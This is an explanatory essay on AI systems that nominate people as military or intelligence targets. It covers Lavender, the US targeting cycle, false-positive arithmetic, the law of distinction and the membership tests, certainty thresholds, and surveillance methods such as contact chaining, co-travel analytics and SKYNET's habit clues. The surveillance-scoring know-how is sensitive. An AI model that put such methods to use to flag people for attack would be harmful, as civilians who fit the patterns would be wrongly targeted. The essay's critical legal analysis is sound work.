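# AI systems that nominate people as intelligence or military targets, and what it takes to align them

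## What a target nomination system does and what alignment means for it

A target nomination system is software that searches surveillance data and proposes people for military or intelligence officers to watch, capture or attack. It is a kind of decision-support system, a program that analyses data and makes recommendations while a human formally makes the decision. Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now increasingly train them on large bodies of data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. The most widely reported example of a target nomination system is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to score residents of Gaza, according to journalists and Human Rights Watch. The military describes it as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Public knowledge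 of such systems comes largely from leaked documents and interviews with unnamed officers, and governments dispute much of it.

### One nomination from start to finish

The following case is invented, but its clues come from what Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 about the Israeli tools, and its later steps come from published military doctrine. A man repairs mobile phones in a town that an armed group controls. An intelligence agency collects call records, phone locations and chat group memberships for everyone in the town. Software compares each resident with people the agency already believes are members of the armed group. The repairer shares a chat group with two of them and keeps switching handsets, so the software gives him a high score for how likely he is to be a member. The software proposes the name of anyone who scores above a threshold that officers have already chosen, and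 his score is above it.

From this point people handle the case. An analyst opens an electronic folder on the man, adds information from other sources, and records the function he supposedly performs for the group. A reviewer checks the intelligence. A board of operations and intelligence officers, with a legal adviser, considers whether attacking him would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. The commander approves a strike. An aircrew confirms that the man below is the one in the folder, then fires. Analysts assess the result. Formally, people make every decision, but everyone who opens the folder starts from the software's estimate that the man is probably a fighter.

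### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call this sequence the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on the subject, divides it into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance on targets.
2. Staff develop possible targets and rank them.
3. Specialists match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the harm to bystanders.
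4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess what the action achieved.

Nomination begins the second phase. A person identified as a potential target becomes a "target development nomination". Once there is enough intelligence on him, he moves to a candidate list, and a validation board decides whether targeting him would meet the commander's criteria and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may use force). If it would, he goes on the joint target list. Subordinate commands later pick names from that list and propose them for action in a set period. The US manual also calls this later request a "nomination", but software that scores a population is used for the earlier nomination, before validation.

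Some of the checks are weaker than the diagram suggests. Intelligence agencies can vet a candidate if the commander thinks the staff may have mischaracterised them, but this vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies' capacity, and the commander can proceed despite an agency's doubts. Software that produces more candidates does not add people to vet them. Targets that appear during the current operation, usually within a 24-hour window, go through a faster process called dynamic targeting. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target when the force acts.

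NATO's equivalent manual, *AJP-3.9*, warns explicitly that calling someone a target does not make an attack on him lawful; a legal assessment has to come first. NATO also requires positive identification of both function and location. The aircrew can check the repairer's location and perhaps his face, but they cannot see his function from the air. For that they depend on the folder, which began with the score.

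### Autonomous weapons and image recognition

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a nomination system has no weapon to release. The US Defense Department's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the most commonly cited one, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operators of the Israeli-made Harpy, for example, launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that the Israeli nomination tools fall outside that category, because a human separately decides on and carries out the attack. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), published on the blog of the International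 Committee of the Red Cross, points out that a mistaken identification by an autonomous weapon does harm directly, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it.

The line between a nomination system and an autonomous weapon is clear in law but less clear in practice. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law writing in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), treats the selection of a target without human intervention as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. He also shows that selection is a series of filters in which staff discover a possible target, develop the file, test the intelligence, validate, nominate, and identify the target again just before the strike. A nomination system takes over the discovery and part of the development. The officers still choose, but from a list that software has already narrowed from a whole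 population. Wood and colleagues warn that people can hand the weight of deciding who might live or die to a recommendation while remaining the formal decision-makers, a hazard they consider less acute for autonomous weapons.

This distinction matters legally because the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers systems that "identify, select, and engage a target", which excludes nomination software. Even a binding treaty on these terms would not regulate the software that proposed the phone repairer. The talks have also produced little. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.

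Nominating people also differs from recognising objects in images, such as vehicles or buildings in drone footage, the task that Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, began with. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, size and heat, from its functional ones, meaning what it does for the enemy, and warn that function is often hard to discern. A tank's function can usually be inferred from its shape, because anything with that shape is almost certainly military equipment. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly observes that weapons that attack only equipment can often rely on very distinct markers of a platform type. Membership of an armed group has no distinctive shape, so software has to infer it from behaviour that fighters share with many other people. Buildings can pose the same problem when their status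 depends on how they are used. The ICRC post gives the example of software that looks for temporary command centres and mistakes a peaceful gathering for one.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The software infers who is a valid target, so it makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people live in the area and 20 of them are valid targets. The base rate, the share of valid targets in the population searched, is 2%. The software scores everyone and nominates the 65 people whose scores are above the threshold.

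| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 49 people whom the software wrongly nominated are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who is not a valid target, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. The 4 valid targets whom the software passed over are misses, so the miss rate is 4 of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of nominated people who are valid targets, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. An official could truthfully say that the software clears 95% of the people it should clear, even though about three in four of the people it nominates are not valid targets.

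Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If officers raise it until the software nominates only 10 valid targets and 10 other people, precision rises to 50% and the false positive rate drops to about 1%, but the software now misses half of the valid targets. Officers have to decide where to set the threshold, because the scores don't determine it. In the field they do this without the table, since nobody has a list of the 20 valid targets.

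### Intelligence targets and military targets

Where the line should go depends on what happens to the people above it. An intelligence target is someone an agency watches, puts on a list, questions or detains. A military target here means someone a force attacks. The software may be identical for both. Wood and colleagues point out that systems for analysing intelligence and for nominating targets can be equally inaccurate and make the same mistakes, and that only the significance of the output differs.

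That difference is very large. Surveilling the wrong man invades his privacy, and detaining him takes away his liberty, perhaps for years. But surveillance also yields new evidence, which may show within weeks that he repairs phones, and a state can release a prisoner. An attack cannot be undone, and it kills the person whose later conduct would have exposed the mistake. It may also kill his family and neighbours.

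Watching people and killing them require different thresholds, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that a nominated person is a valid target, H the harm of acting against the wrong person, and B the loss from leaving a valid target alone. Acting does less expected harm than holding back only if (1 − p) × H is smaller than p × B, which means that p must exceed H / (H + B). If wrongly watching someone is one-ninth as bad as leaving a valid target alone, the threshold is 10%. If wrongly killing someone is nine times as bad as leaving a valid target alone, the threshold is 90%. A name drawn at random from the 65 in the table has a 25% chance of being a valid target, which is high enough for watching but far too low for killing. The weights are invented, and the law on attacks does not reduce to a calculation of this kind, but any plausible weights would make the threshold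 for killing higher than the threshold for watching.

The practical danger is that a list an agency compiled for surveillance, with a low bar for inclusion, can become a strike list without any change to the software. Human Rights Watch warns that a machine-generated label of "terrorist", a term that the law of war does not define, may expose someone to arrest or lethal attack.

### The case for and against

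Supporters of these systems first cite their speed. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that digital tools let them produce as many targets in days as once took a year. Supporters also argue that software applies the same rule to every person, while tired analysts differ from one another, and that its scores are not affected by the anger a soldier may feel after losing a friend.

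Opponents answer that speed is dangerous because it can leave too little time for the checks that lawful attacks depend on. The ICRC adds that enemies will try to deceive the software by tampering with its data. Supporters have little evidence on their side so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early US military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software reduced it, though the rise does not prove that the software was the cause. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), Guyot and Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist.

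### What alignment means here

Speed and consistency are useful only if the system nominates the right people. If a consistently applied rule contains a mistake, the mistake is repeated for everyone who fits the rule. A target nomination system is aligned to the extent that the people it nominates match the people its operators may lawfully and ethically intend to target. Software that perfectly predicted whom a commander wanted dead would still not be aligned if the commander wanted to kill civilians.

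The match can fail because the system works from the wrong definition of a target. Suppose the agency counts as a "member" anyone on the armed group's payroll, including clerks and teachers who never fight. Even if the software scores 100% in every test against the agency's labels, it will still nominate people who are not lawful targets. Human Rights Watch raises this worry about the Israeli tools, noting that the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups". Israel links those organisations to a militant faction, and they deny the link. Whether such labels entered the training data is not public. If they did, more data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

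A system with a sound definition of a target can still be bad at estimating who meets it. In the phone repairer's case, the agency was rightly looking for fighters, but the clues led to a wrong estimate. Better data can help, and so can testing the system on people whose status investigators have established by other means.

The definition and the estimates may also both be reasonable while the process around the software defeats its safeguards. If a commander demands more names, officers may lower the threshold, and a reviewer who had an hour for each folder may now have a few minutes. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human Rights Watch fears, in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain*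 (2026), that life-and-death decisions will become "de facto automated" although a human still signs them. Retraining the software would not fix these problems. Nor would a better accuracy figure, which measures only how well the software's estimates match the labels that testers took to be true.

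## Who may be nominated, and how sure an operator must be

Whether a nominated person is a valid target is first a legal question, and the law of armed conflict answers it for each person individually, based on what that person is or does. The law gives much less guidance on how certain an attacker must be, but anyone who sets a threshold on a score has to decide that.

### The test for one person

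The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mostly covers wars between states. More than 170 states have ratified it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Both accept that customary law still binds them to the core rule of distinction, under which forces may attack only fighters and military objects. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as obligatory. Fewer treaty rules cover wars between a state and an armed group, and customary law fills many of the gaps.

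For the phone repairer in the earlier example, a legal adviser would work through five questions.

1. Is he a combatant? Article 48 requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians at all times. Members of a state's armed forces are combatants, apart from medics and chaplains, and the enemy may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as everyone who is not a member of such forces.
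2. If he is a civilian, is he fighting anyway? Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".
3. Is there doubt about his status? Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian if so.
4. Has the force checked? Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian, and must call the attack off if a mistake becomes apparent.
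5. Would the attack harm too many other people? The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Proportionality protects bystanders. It cannot turn a civilian into a lawful target, however useful his death would be.

Direct participation is narrower than helping the enemy. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the other side's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction; the harm must follow directly from the act; and the person must be acting in support of one side against another. Mending a fighter's handset doesn't meet the second condition because any harm is too many steps away. Wiring a handset into a detonator for tomorrow's ambush would meet all three.

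This test includes none of the clues that raised the repairer's score. Sharing a chat group and switching phones are not hostile acts. They matter only as evidence that he may be doing something that meets the test, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who are not fighters do the same things.

### Who belongs to an armed group

Armies record who their soldiers are, but armed groups usually keep their membership secret, and states disagree about what counts as membership. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, defines it by function. A group's armed wing consists only of people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. The enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep. Everyone else around the group remains a civilian, including the staff of its political and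 humanitarian wings. The ICRC adds that membership cannot depend on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error", and much of what software can learn from a list of contacts is information of this kind.

The US test is broader. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) treats anyone who is formally or functionally part of an armed group as open to attack at all times, because members share the group's hostile intent and the group can give them a combat role at any time. Functional members include people whose work resembles combat support or "combat service support" in a regular army, the second of which includes supply and catering. The manual excludes people who merely sympathise with the group. Because members often hide their affiliation, it also lists indirect signs of membership, including some that a phone's location history can suggest: entering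 safehouses that are closed to outsiders, travelling along the group's clandestine routes, and travelling with its members in remote places.

The two tests sort some people differently:

| Person | ICRC test | US manual |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter who regularly joins attacks | Target at any time | Target at any time |
| Bomb-maker with no specific operation in view | Civilian | Probably a member |
| Cook for a fighting unit who never fights | Civilian | Possibly a member |
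| Official in the group's political wing with no military role | Civilian | Civilian, but the manual gives no warning about such wings |

There is a serious argument for the US position. An army may lawfully bomb its enemy's supply troops, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), a law journal article comparing the two tests, points out that the ICRC would generally protect people who do the same jobs for an armed group. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group in the DoD Law of War Manual* accepts this criticism of the ICRC and finds the overall US approach reasonable, but objects to the list of signs of membership. The Pentagon took many of them from court cases about whether the government could keep holding prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and a state may detain people whom it may not kill. One US court called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership,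 but in a town that an armed group governs, residents may have no other guesthouse or road to use.

Leaving a group is harder under the US test than joining it. A former member has to show the opposing forces "clearly and affirmatively" that he has left. He might do so by joining a reconciliation programme or swearing loyalty to the government. The passage of time helps him only if there are other signs too. Just Security notes that meeting this requirement may be impossible in practice for someone who still lives under the group's control, and that the requirement could allow a force to strike on outdated intelligence. A database increases that risk, because an old record of membership stays in it until somebody removes it.

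The choice of legal test changes a system's measured precision even if the software stays the same. In the earlier example, 16 of the 65 people nominated were valid targets. Suppose six of those 16 cook or keep accounts for the group and never fight. Under the US test, precision could still be about 25%, but under the ICRC's it drops to 10 of 65, or about 15%. A reported precision figure is therefore incomplete unless the developer also names the test.

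### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a challenge by two human rights groups to the army's targeted killing of suspected militants in the occupied territories. The government argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel high court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the court rejected that category and held that suspects remain civilians who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

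The court then read "for such time" broadly. A person who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks can be targeted even while resting between them, because the court regarded each rest as preparation for the next attack. This reading is close to the ICRC's concept of continuous combat function. The court also counted people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out as direct participants, but not people who sell militants food or medicine, give them money or spread their propaganda.

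In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Justices Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch declined to rule for or against targeted killing in general. They wrote that the military must examine each case beforehand and an independent investigation must examine it afterwards. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings* lists four conditions. First, the army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity before an attack, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. Second, it may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. Third, the harm to bystanders must be proportionate. The fourth condition is the independent investigation afterwards, and the state may owe compensation to innocent victims.

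This approach requires the most evidence of the three, since the army has to know what a person does as well as whom he knows. The Israeli government has since taken a wider view of who can be targeted. In its 2015 report on the previous year's war in Gaza, it treated members of organised armed groups as open to attack because of their membership alone.

### Doubt in the US manual

Until 2023 the Pentagon denied that the law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and could reward defenders who hide among civilians. Academics and members of Congress objected for years. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position, and its general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced a "legal duty to presume" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders must now presume that a person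 is protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise.

The presumption's practical demands are less clear. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that a commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the person is a military objective. The belief has to rest on more than "mere speculation", and being a man of fighting age is not enough by itself. But the department sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt". How much doubt is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the danger to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected.

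The 2023 edition also gives examples of what verification involves:

- reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is
- checking the location against lists of protected sites
- reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives
- gathering more information, for example by watching the target from the air
- confirming just before a planned attack that the person is the intended target

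The first item is the hardest for a nomination system. A reviewer who sees only a score and a few supporting facts can check those facts, but needs to know how the system performed on other people to tell how reliable the score is.

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. A former military legal adviser writing in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns* objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status must be able to explain what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption, which the manual does not specify. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, found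 the new interpretation significant but its implementation confusing.

The wording could also let an officer treat a high score as the "information" that defeats the presumption. Human Rights Watch warns that such tools are used to build up suspicion about each member of a population, whereas the law starts by presuming that each of them is a civilian. A score should therefore count only to the extent that it is good evidence about the person, and the officer has probably not seen the tests that would show whether it is.

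The 2023 wording is probably still in force. Just Security's *Law of War Manual*, a running collection of articles on the subject, listed no announcement of a new edition among its latest entries in late November 2026. But a duty to verify has little effect without staff to carry it out, and the institutions around the manual have changed more than its wording. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained in March 2026 of "stupid rules of engagement", and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accused his department of deliberately weakening the offices meant to secure compliance with the laws of war. Later that month, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of military legal offices, as the Pentagon's own news service reported in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026). *Senior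 officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the department gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that the backlash might bring part of it back.

### Outside armed conflict, and on watchlists

All of this applies only in an armed conflict. The ICRC treats organised violence that falls short of one as a matter for law enforcement, even if terrorists are responsible. Human rights law then governs the use of force, and under the UN's 1990 principles for police, officers may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Membership of a violent organisation does not meet that standard, so a system that assigns a man a 99% probability of membership has not shown that he is about to kill someone.

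Surveillance must meet a separate test under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Israel and the United States have both joined. The treaty forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Human Rights Watch explains that the UN committee that interprets it requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate to its purpose. In wartime, the laws of war affect what counts as arbitrary. Even so, collecting everyone's call records to find a few fighters needs its own justification, which the state owes to the people who never appear on any list as well as to those who do.

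Watchlists require even less evidence. The US government's 2013 *Watchlisting Guidance*, which The Intercept published in 2014, lets officials nominate someone as a suspected terrorist on "reasonable suspicion". This standard requires more than a hunch but less than US police need for an arrest. It may be defensible for a list that leads to extra questions at an airport, but it falls far short of what an attack requires.

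### The cost of being wrong

The earlier comparison of watching people and killing them rested on a rule from decision theory: act only if the expected cost of acting is no greater than the expected cost of holding back. For attacks, let p be the probability that a person is a valid target, Cw the cost of a wrongful attack, and Cm the cost of wrongly sparing a valid target. The condition (1 − p) × Cw ≤ p × Cm then rearranges to

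**p ≥ Cw / (Cw + Cm)**

How sure an operator must be depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors. The earlier ratio of nine to one requires the operator to be 90% sure, and a ratio of 99 to one requires 99%.

Conversely, a force willing to strike at probability p is acting as if Cw were at most p / (1 − p) times Cm. If it attacked people drawn at random from the earlier list, where about 25% were valid targets, it would be treating killing a civilian as at most a third as bad as letting a fighter go. Journalists have reported 90% accuracy for Lavender. If that figure were the probability that each person was a valid target, the force would be treating killing a civilian as at most nine times as bad as letting a fighter go.

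Cm should include only the harm that this particular attack would prevent. If the force could arrest the man next week, attacking now prevents little harm. With Cw at 9, lowering Cm from 1 to 0.2 raises the threshold from 90% to about 98%. Harm to bystanders also raises the threshold, because it counts against attacking whether or not the man is a fighter. If that harm is K, the condition becomes p ≥ (Cw + K) / (Cw + Cm). With Cw at 9, Cm at 1 and K at 0.5, the threshold is 95%. If K exceeds Cm, no degree of certainty is enough.

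Philosophers disagree about what this calculation should include. Adil Haque, a legal philosopher at Rutgers University, addresses the problem in "Killing in the Fog of War" (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017). He rejects the common view among lawyers that the required certainty varies with military need, a view close to the Pentagon's list of factors. He argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe the person is a legitimate target. In his account, killing a civilian is much harder to justify than failing to prevent a death, because the attacker does the killing himself, whereas a fighter who escapes may or may not kill and is responsible if he does. It would therefore be a mistake to count one life on each side and set the threshold at 50%.

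Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in "Risky Killing and the Ethics of War" (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, given the evidence, that he was innocent. An attacker who ignores a 40% chance that his victim is a civilian shows him less respect than one who ignores a 2% chance, even if both victims turn out to be civilians. Lazar uses this to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers who have done nothing to deserve it. On his view, Cw rises with the attacker's doubt. Suppose Cw is 9 when the attacker is practically certain and rises by 0.9 for each percentage point of doubt, while Cm stays at 1. The threshold then rises from 90% to about 94%. These numbers are invented, but any version of Lazar's view in which doubt adds to the wrong will raise the threshold.

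Many lawyers would object to this exercise because the law sets no number. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the doubt rule covers only "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information. The US manual also avoids a fixed standard. Avoiding a number makes sense because a soldier under fire cannot calculate a probability, the harms have no agreed unit, and an official figure of 90% might encourage officers to stop looking for evidence once they reached it.

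These reasons are persuasive for a patrol at a checkpoint but weaker for a system that scores a population, because its operators must choose a threshold. In setting it, they decide how many civilians the force will put at risk for each fighter it finds, even if no legal document mentions a ratio. The better response to the objection is to treat the formula as a minimum condition. An attack that fails it is unjustified on the attacker's own values, but passing it does not make an attack lawful. The formula also needs a true probability, and a score of 0.9 is a true probability only if about nine in ten of the people who receive it are valid targets.

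### Whether a score alone can be enough

Suppose the probability is genuine and high, but comes entirely from statistics. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades and call the problem the proof paradox. In an example by the legal scholar Charles Nesson (1979), 25 prisoners are in a yard, and a distant witness sees 24 kill a guard while one hides. Prosecutors pick a prisoner at random. He is 96% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict him on that probability alone.

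A military version goes like this. A hundred men are staying in a compound, and a force knows that 96 are fighters and four are civilian labourers. One man walks out alone. The force knows nothing else about him, and it requires 95% certainty. Three plausible claims now conflict:

1. As far as certainty is concerned, a force may attack a person once the probability that he is a valid target reaches the required threshold.
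2. The headcount makes it 96% probable that this man is a valid target.
3. A force may not kill a man on evidence that would apply in exactly the same way to each of the four labourers.

They cannot all be true, since claims 1 and 2 permit the attack and claim 3 forbids it.

The most direct way out is to give up claim 3. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that all evidence is probabilistic. We trust an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and that is a statistic too. Preferring individual evidence can also lead to more civilian deaths. If a force attacked 1,000 people on headcounts like this one, it would expect to kill 40 civilians. If it relied instead on informants who named each man but were right only 80% of the time, it would expect to kill 200, and the extra 160 would be no better off for having been named.

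Others give up claim 1 because they think a high probability is not enough. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986) that evidence has to be causally connected to the fact it is supposed to prove. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a related test, called sensitivity, based on whether the evidence would have been different if the person were innocent. A witness who sees a man fire a rifle would probably not have reported it if the man had stayed at home, but the headcount would have been the same whichever man walked out. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also argue that punishing people on the basis of group statistics weakens the incentive to obey the law, because obeying it does little to protect anyone from punishment. Likewise, if a force kills men for fitting a pattern, a civilian who fits it has less to gain by staying out of the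 fight.

Claim 2 is the weakest in practice. The example assumes that 96 of the 100 men are fighters. A real force has to estimate that share, usually from earlier cases its own analysts labelled, and choose which group to count. The man who walks out is one of the people in the compound, but he is also one of the men over 60, the men carrying tools and the men who leave at dawn. Each group may have a different percentage of fighters.

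A score from nomination software uses data about the particular person, unlike a bare headcount, but that does not make it sensitive. The repairer's score is high partly because he keeps switching handsets, but he repairs phones for a living and would switch them just as often if he had never met a fighter. An intercepted message in which he agrees to place a bomb would be sensitive, since he would be very unlikely to send it if he were only a repairer. For each item in a folder, reviewers can ask whether they would expect to see it if he were a civilian with the same job, family and address. If they would expect to see every item, the folder contains little besides a description of the kind of person he is.

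The law favours this kind of individual evidence but does not quite require it. The US rule against targeting someone merely for being a man of fighting age seems to ban targeting based on group statistics, though it could equally reflect that most such men are not fighters. The Israeli court requires verified information about the person's own activity, which is harder to satisfy with a pattern.

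Schauer is right that all evidence is probabilistic, and a force that could not learn more would have little reason to prefer a weaker informant to a stronger statistic. But when the target comes from a list, the force can usually learn more, and the duty to verify applies for as long as checking is feasible. Suppose that more surveillance would reveal the truth about the man, and that the delay would do harm d. Attacking now has an expected harm of (1 − p) × Cw, so it is better to wait whenever d is smaller than that. With p at 95%, Cw at 9 and Cm at 1, the expected harm of attacking now is 0.45. The force should therefore keep watching, even though the man is above the 90% threshold, unless the delay would do nearly half as much harm as letting a fighter go altogether. Real surveillance is less reliable, so the force should accept less harm from delay than this figure suggests. When a man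 spends his days in the same shop, taking a few more days to watch who comes in and what he does for them would probably do very little harm.

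## Association analysis: judging people by their contacts and movements

The phone repairer got his high score without doing anything hostile. The software used association analysis, which infers something about a person from their contacts, shared devices, group memberships and movements. It relies on metadata, which shows who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what they said. Analysts can start from a known suspect and work outwards through his contacts, or they can search everybody's records for people who behave like him, including people he has never met.

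### Contact chaining

Intelligence agencies call the outward search contact chaining. Software shows each phone number or account as a point and each call or message as a line between two points. A line can also represent being in the same place at the same time. People in direct contact with the suspect are one "hop" away, their contacts are two hops away, and so on.

The National Academies' *Use Cases and Use Case Categories*, based partly on briefings from the US National Security Agency (NSA), illustrates this with Somali pirates. An analyst looks up 18 days of calls to and from target A, then does the same for target B, who often talks to A. Three unknown people have been in contact with both. One of them, C, has also been in contact with other known pirates, so C may connect two networks. The evidence against C is fairly strong because C has links to several known pirates. A single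 link is much weaker evidence, and the National Academies note that analysts rule out many contacts, such as a car mechanic or an IT help desk. They should also rule out the phone repairer, but they can do so only if they know his job.

The number of people in a contact chain grows fast with each hop. If everyone has 40 contacts and no two people share any, one suspect leads to 40 people at one hop, 1,600 at two and 64,000 at three. Real friends share contacts, which slows the growth, but a helpline or a busy shop can connect thousands of strangers. The PCLOB, the US government's privacy and civil liberties watchdog, reported that 14 court orders in one year let the government collect 434 million records on more than 19 million phone numbers, most of them probably two hops from the original suspect. That averages over 1.3 million numbers per order. If each order started from one phone and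 no contacts overlapped, each phone would need about 1,160 contacts to reach that total in two hops.

The NSA could once go three hops when it searched Americans' phone records. Breslow (2014), in *What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?*, reports that a presidential review board found the NSA went that far in only "a very few instances". In January 2014 President Obama announced a limit of two hops. In the invented case, leaving out the third hop removes more than 97% of the people. Even two hops may reach almost everyone in a town of 1,000 people, in which case being two hops from a fighter is not evidence of anything.

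A mistake near the start of a chain of contacts affects everything after it. According to FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019), an official said that phone companies had given the NSA inaccurate first-hop data. Some records wrongly showed that one number had been in contact with another, so every contact the agency then collected through the second number came from a link that didn't exist.

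### Movements and habits

Location records let analysts find people who travel with a suspect even if they never call him. The NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), a leaked internal study, compares about a dozen tools for doing this. In the basic procedure, an analyst lists which cell towers the suspect's phone used and when, looks for other phones at the same towers at about the same times, and ranks those phones by how often they match. One tool gave a pair of phones a point if they appeared in the same area within an hour of each other, and half a point if within two hours.

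If a fighter takes a bus through six towns with 40 other passengers, everyone on the bus whose phone uses the same network has the same high score after one trip. After ten trips, the occasional passengers have dropped down the ranking and the bus driver is at the top.

The NSA study recognised this problem and distinguished people who move in similar ways from people who travel together because of a relationship. It acknowledged that the results could be "enormous" and that dense areas were particularly difficult. It also warned against excluding people who seemed to be there by chance, because the agency might not know about their relationship. Keeping such people in the results is reasonable when the next step is to look more closely. On a list of people to attack, it would reverse the presumption of civilian status, since a person would remain a suspect until somebody explained their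 journey.

Analysts also look for habits. Most of the clues below come from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked presentation on a programme that searched phone records from Pakistan. The clues about chat groups and changes of address come from Human Rights Watch's description of a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit. Lavender reportedly uses similar clues. The explanations in the other two columns are illustrative.

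| Clue | Why it might suggest a fighter or courier | Who else fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular travel on a suspect's route | They may be working together | Bus drivers, traders, relatives |
| Frequent changes of SIM card or handset | He may be avoiding surveillance | People looking for cheaper calls, phone repairers |
| Few calls, all of them incoming | The phone may be only for receiving orders | People who cannot afford to make calls |
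| A phone that is often off | He may be hiding his movements | People without reliable electricity |
| A chat group shared with a suspected member | They may belong to the same organisation | Neighbours, classmates, customers |
| Frequent changes of address | He may be in hiding | Seasonal workers, families fleeing the war |

Combining clues often helps to rule out innocent people, but less than it seems to, because one fact about a person's life can produce several clues at once. Suppose that each of four clues applies to 10% of civilians. If the clues were unrelated, only one civilian in 10,000 would match all four. But if 2% of civilians are migrant labourers who match all four because they travel in groups, stay away overnight, change SIM cards between regions and keep their phones off to save power, then at least one civilian in 50 matches, which is at least 200 times as many.

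### SKYNET's search for couriers

SKYNET is the best-documented attempt to find people by their habits. Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and relied on couriers, so a courier could lead the United States to a leader. When The Intercept (2015) published the SKYNET slides, which Edward Snowden had leaked, it noted that the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier, partly through calling patterns. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the programme.

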